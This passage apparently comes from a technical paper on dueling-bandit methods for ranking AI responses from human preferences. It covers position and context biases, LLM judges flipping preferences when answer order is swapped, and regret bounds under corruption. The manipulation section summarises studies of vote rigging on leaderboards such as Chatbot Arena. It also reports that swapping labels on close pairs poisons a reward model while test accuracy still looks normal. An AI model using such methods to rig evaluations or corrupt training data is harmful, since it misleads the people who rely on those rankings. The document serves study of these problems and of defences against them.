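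A larger problem is that low regret may no longer mean the learner did well. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and raters need to get used to A. A beats B with probability 0.9 if A appeared in the previous round and 0.4 if it did not. A learner that always shows B has zero regret, because B scores 0.6 to A's 0.4 in every round of that run. If it had always shown A, A would have scored 0.9 from the second round on.

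Giving each comparison to a rater who has not seen the earlier ones removes this dependence, but it requires many more raters. Putting unrelated questions in random order needs fewer raters and spreads the influence of earlier items more evenly, but it does not help if raters react to the options themselves.

### Position effects

In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social skills in language models, response B received 43.63 per cent of votes and response A 39.23 per cent, so B won 52.7 per cent of the votes cast for either response. Gienapp and colleagues had raters judge 377 pairs in both orders and found no measurable effect of order on agreement. Larger sets may be more vulnerable to order effects. Wu describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one.

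Language models can be worse in this respect. When Jha swapped the order of two responses, three language models used as judges reversed their preference on 24 to 45 per cent of the items.

Random ordering repairs much of this. Let F(i, j) be the chance that option i wins when it comes first. If a fresh coin toss decides the order in every round, the chance that i beats j is

$$Q(i,j) = \tfrac12 F(i,j) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - F(j,i)\bigr).$$

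Q(i, j) and Q(j, i) always sum to one, so Q is a valid preference matrix and the bounds for duels apply to it. If the first position adds the same amount to every option's chance of winning, the effect cancels and Q equals P. If a tired rater keeps clicking the same side, random ordering gives both options an equal chance of winning. The winner under Q can differ from the winner under P only when position matters more for some pairs than for others, as with errors that fall mainly on close pairs.

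The learner has to draw a new random order in each round so that it averages over many orders. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies voters who approve an acceptable option only if they prefer it to everything they have already seen, and finds that the order alone can reverse the result. A single random order shared by all voters is fair on average but can still distort the election in which it is used.

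MiDEX has some protection even without random ordering, because it draws x and y from the same probabilities. A constant advantage for x's slots raises every option's expected estimate equally, so the differences between the estimates do not change in expectation. An algorithm that always puts the current leader first lacks this protection.

### Context effects among candidates

Other options in a subset can change how a response looks. In the decoy effect, a clearly worse version of an option makes that option more attractive. *DeepHalo* (2026) represents this by letting an option's utility depend on the rest of the set:

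$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \cdots$$

Here $v_j(\varnothing)$ is option j's own utility, $v_j(\{k\})$ is the effect of option k being present, and later terms are the effects of larger groups. If C is a decoy for A, $v_A(\{C\})$ is positive. Suppose A and B are otherwise evenly matched and C adds 0.4 to A's utility. With Plackett-Luce noise, A wins about 60 per cent of the rounds that either A or B wins. A learner that pools results from sets containing C would wrongly conclude that A beats B in a duel. Worst-case bounds do not rule out this error, because they allow any matrix but still assume the formula that links the matrix to the winner of a subset.

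In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) tested for context effects with online surveys about 100 food items. People picked the item most similar to a target, sometimes from sets designed to produce context effects and sometimes from random sets. In both cases, the ratio of choices between two items depended on the other items in the set, and the effect was about equally strong, so context effects may be common even in ordinary sets. However, judging similarity is a different task from choosing the best answer.

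Disagreement between raters can produce the same pattern, since a mixture of groups that each follow Plackett-Luce may not follow it as a whole. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this and found that their respondents behaved like a single population. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in preference within all five countries they surveyed, so disagreement is a more likely explanation for choices among AI responses. The pairwise-subset model avoids this problem because its formula is linear in the preference matrix, so if each group follows it, the mixture does too.

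In a duel, the only context is the opponent, and an arbitrary preference matrix already allows for the opponent's effect. If MiDEX's two-option subsets contain equal numbers of copies in random order, and no correction is applied, the probabilities that x wins against y also form a valid preference matrix, whatever the context effects. The bounds then apply to that matrix, although its Borda winner may differ from the one in ordinary duels.

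### Deliberate manipulation

Some voters want to change the result. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking in a simulated version without defences such as bot protection. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences that make such attacks much more expensive. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that hundreds of new votes were enough to alter the ranking in a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes among 129 models. Both results come from simulations and do not show that anyone has manipulated the live ranking.

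Many models are nearly tied, so a few votes can change a ranking without adding much regret. Suppose true preferences are fixed and an attacker changes the preference matrix in C rounds. Each round's regret is between −1 and 1, so changing the matrix shifts it by at most 2, and total regret exceeds the worst-case bound by at most 2C. With ten options and a million duels, the bound for Dueling-EXP3 is about 95,000, and a thousand altered rounds add at most 2,000. Because the true winner is fixed, this holds for expected regret even if the attacker reacts to earlier rounds.

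The count C must include every round in which the attacker would change the targeted option's result if it appeared, even if it does not appear. This matters when the learner rarely shows the target. In the earlier example with ten options, a given losing option appears in only about 0.6 per cent of rounds once MiDEX has settled. An attacker who reserves a thousand votes for that option could keep its results false for about 156,000 rounds, and the extra term could reach 312,000.

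In published bounds, corruption usually includes only the feedback that the attacker changes. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) studies clicks on ranked lists. It adds up the largest change to any displayed item's click feedback in each round and calls the limit on this total the corruption budget, C. The learner sees the altered clicks, but its regret depends on the true preferences.

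For duels with fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves that regret grows more slowly than T whenever the total corruption does. Its algorithm, Versatile-DB, needs no special procedure for corrupted data. This guarantee is for Condorcet regret and does not carry over to the Borda objective.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) considers options with d known features and shows that some regret from manipulation is unavoidable. It proves lower bounds of order d√T without an attack and dC with one. The factor d in dC arises because the attacker can hide the quality of one option until the learner has compared it C times. The learner doesn't know which option this is, so it has to test many of them C times each.

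Which labels are corrupted also matters when developers train a reward model on existing data. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30 per cent of the training pairs and measured how often the resulting model reversed the preferences of one trained on the original labels. Random swaps reversed 20 per cent of preferences, while swapping the pairs with the smallest score differences reversed 40 per cent. Accuracy on the test set stayed above 61 per cent with random swaps, so a routine accuracy check might not reveal the damage.

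Siththaranjan and colleagues identify an incentive for raters to misreport their preferences. If raters consistently do so, their reports form a fixed matrix and all the bounds apply, but the learner finds the winner of their reported preferences rather than their true ones.

### What the worst-case guarantee costs

Most raters are not trying to defeat the learner, but assuming that they are honest and steady does not improve the two-thirds rate, because the hard case behind that rate has fixed preferences. The rate does improve when there is a clear gap between the winner and the other options.

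When there is such a gap, caution adds a lot of regret. In the earlier example, where one option scores 0.59 and the other nine score 0.49, MiDEX with the settings for a million rounds needs about 360,000 rounds to give the best option half the weight. Its total regret is roughly 39,000, a little more than Borda-Confidence-Bound's. A learner that knew the gap and committed to one option after 2,600 duels would have regret of only about 230.

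Settling early would be worse than using MiDEX only if the chosen option later fell behind by more than about 0.039 per round on average over the whole run. An option that starts with a lead of 0.1 would need to shift by about 0.14 for that to happen. In Jha's data, a change of rater pool shifted the difference between two models by only 0.026 (one standard deviation). Worst-case methods therefore seem too cautious for choosing among a few models with a clear leader, at least for pool changes of this kind.

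Worst-case bounds need no model of how raters change, which is useful because the evidence on drift is too thin to build one. That evidence comes from a handful of raters, mostly in other tasks. This argument for them is strongest for a live service, where users and their questions may change far more than two pools of paid raters differ. It is weaker for raters who react to what they have seen, because worst-case bounds still assume something about the cause of change.

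SA-MiDEX, by Akash and colleagues, is a compromise. It explores all options, eliminates weak ones and settles on the best, but keeps using some rounds to check whether the results still fit fixed preferences. If they don't, it switches to a MiDEX-style rule for the rest of the run. Random error and stable disagreement should rarely trigger the switch if each round has a new rater. Many consecutive comparisons by one person or a brief attack might trigger it, and the learner would then keep exploring more widely even after preferences returned to normal.
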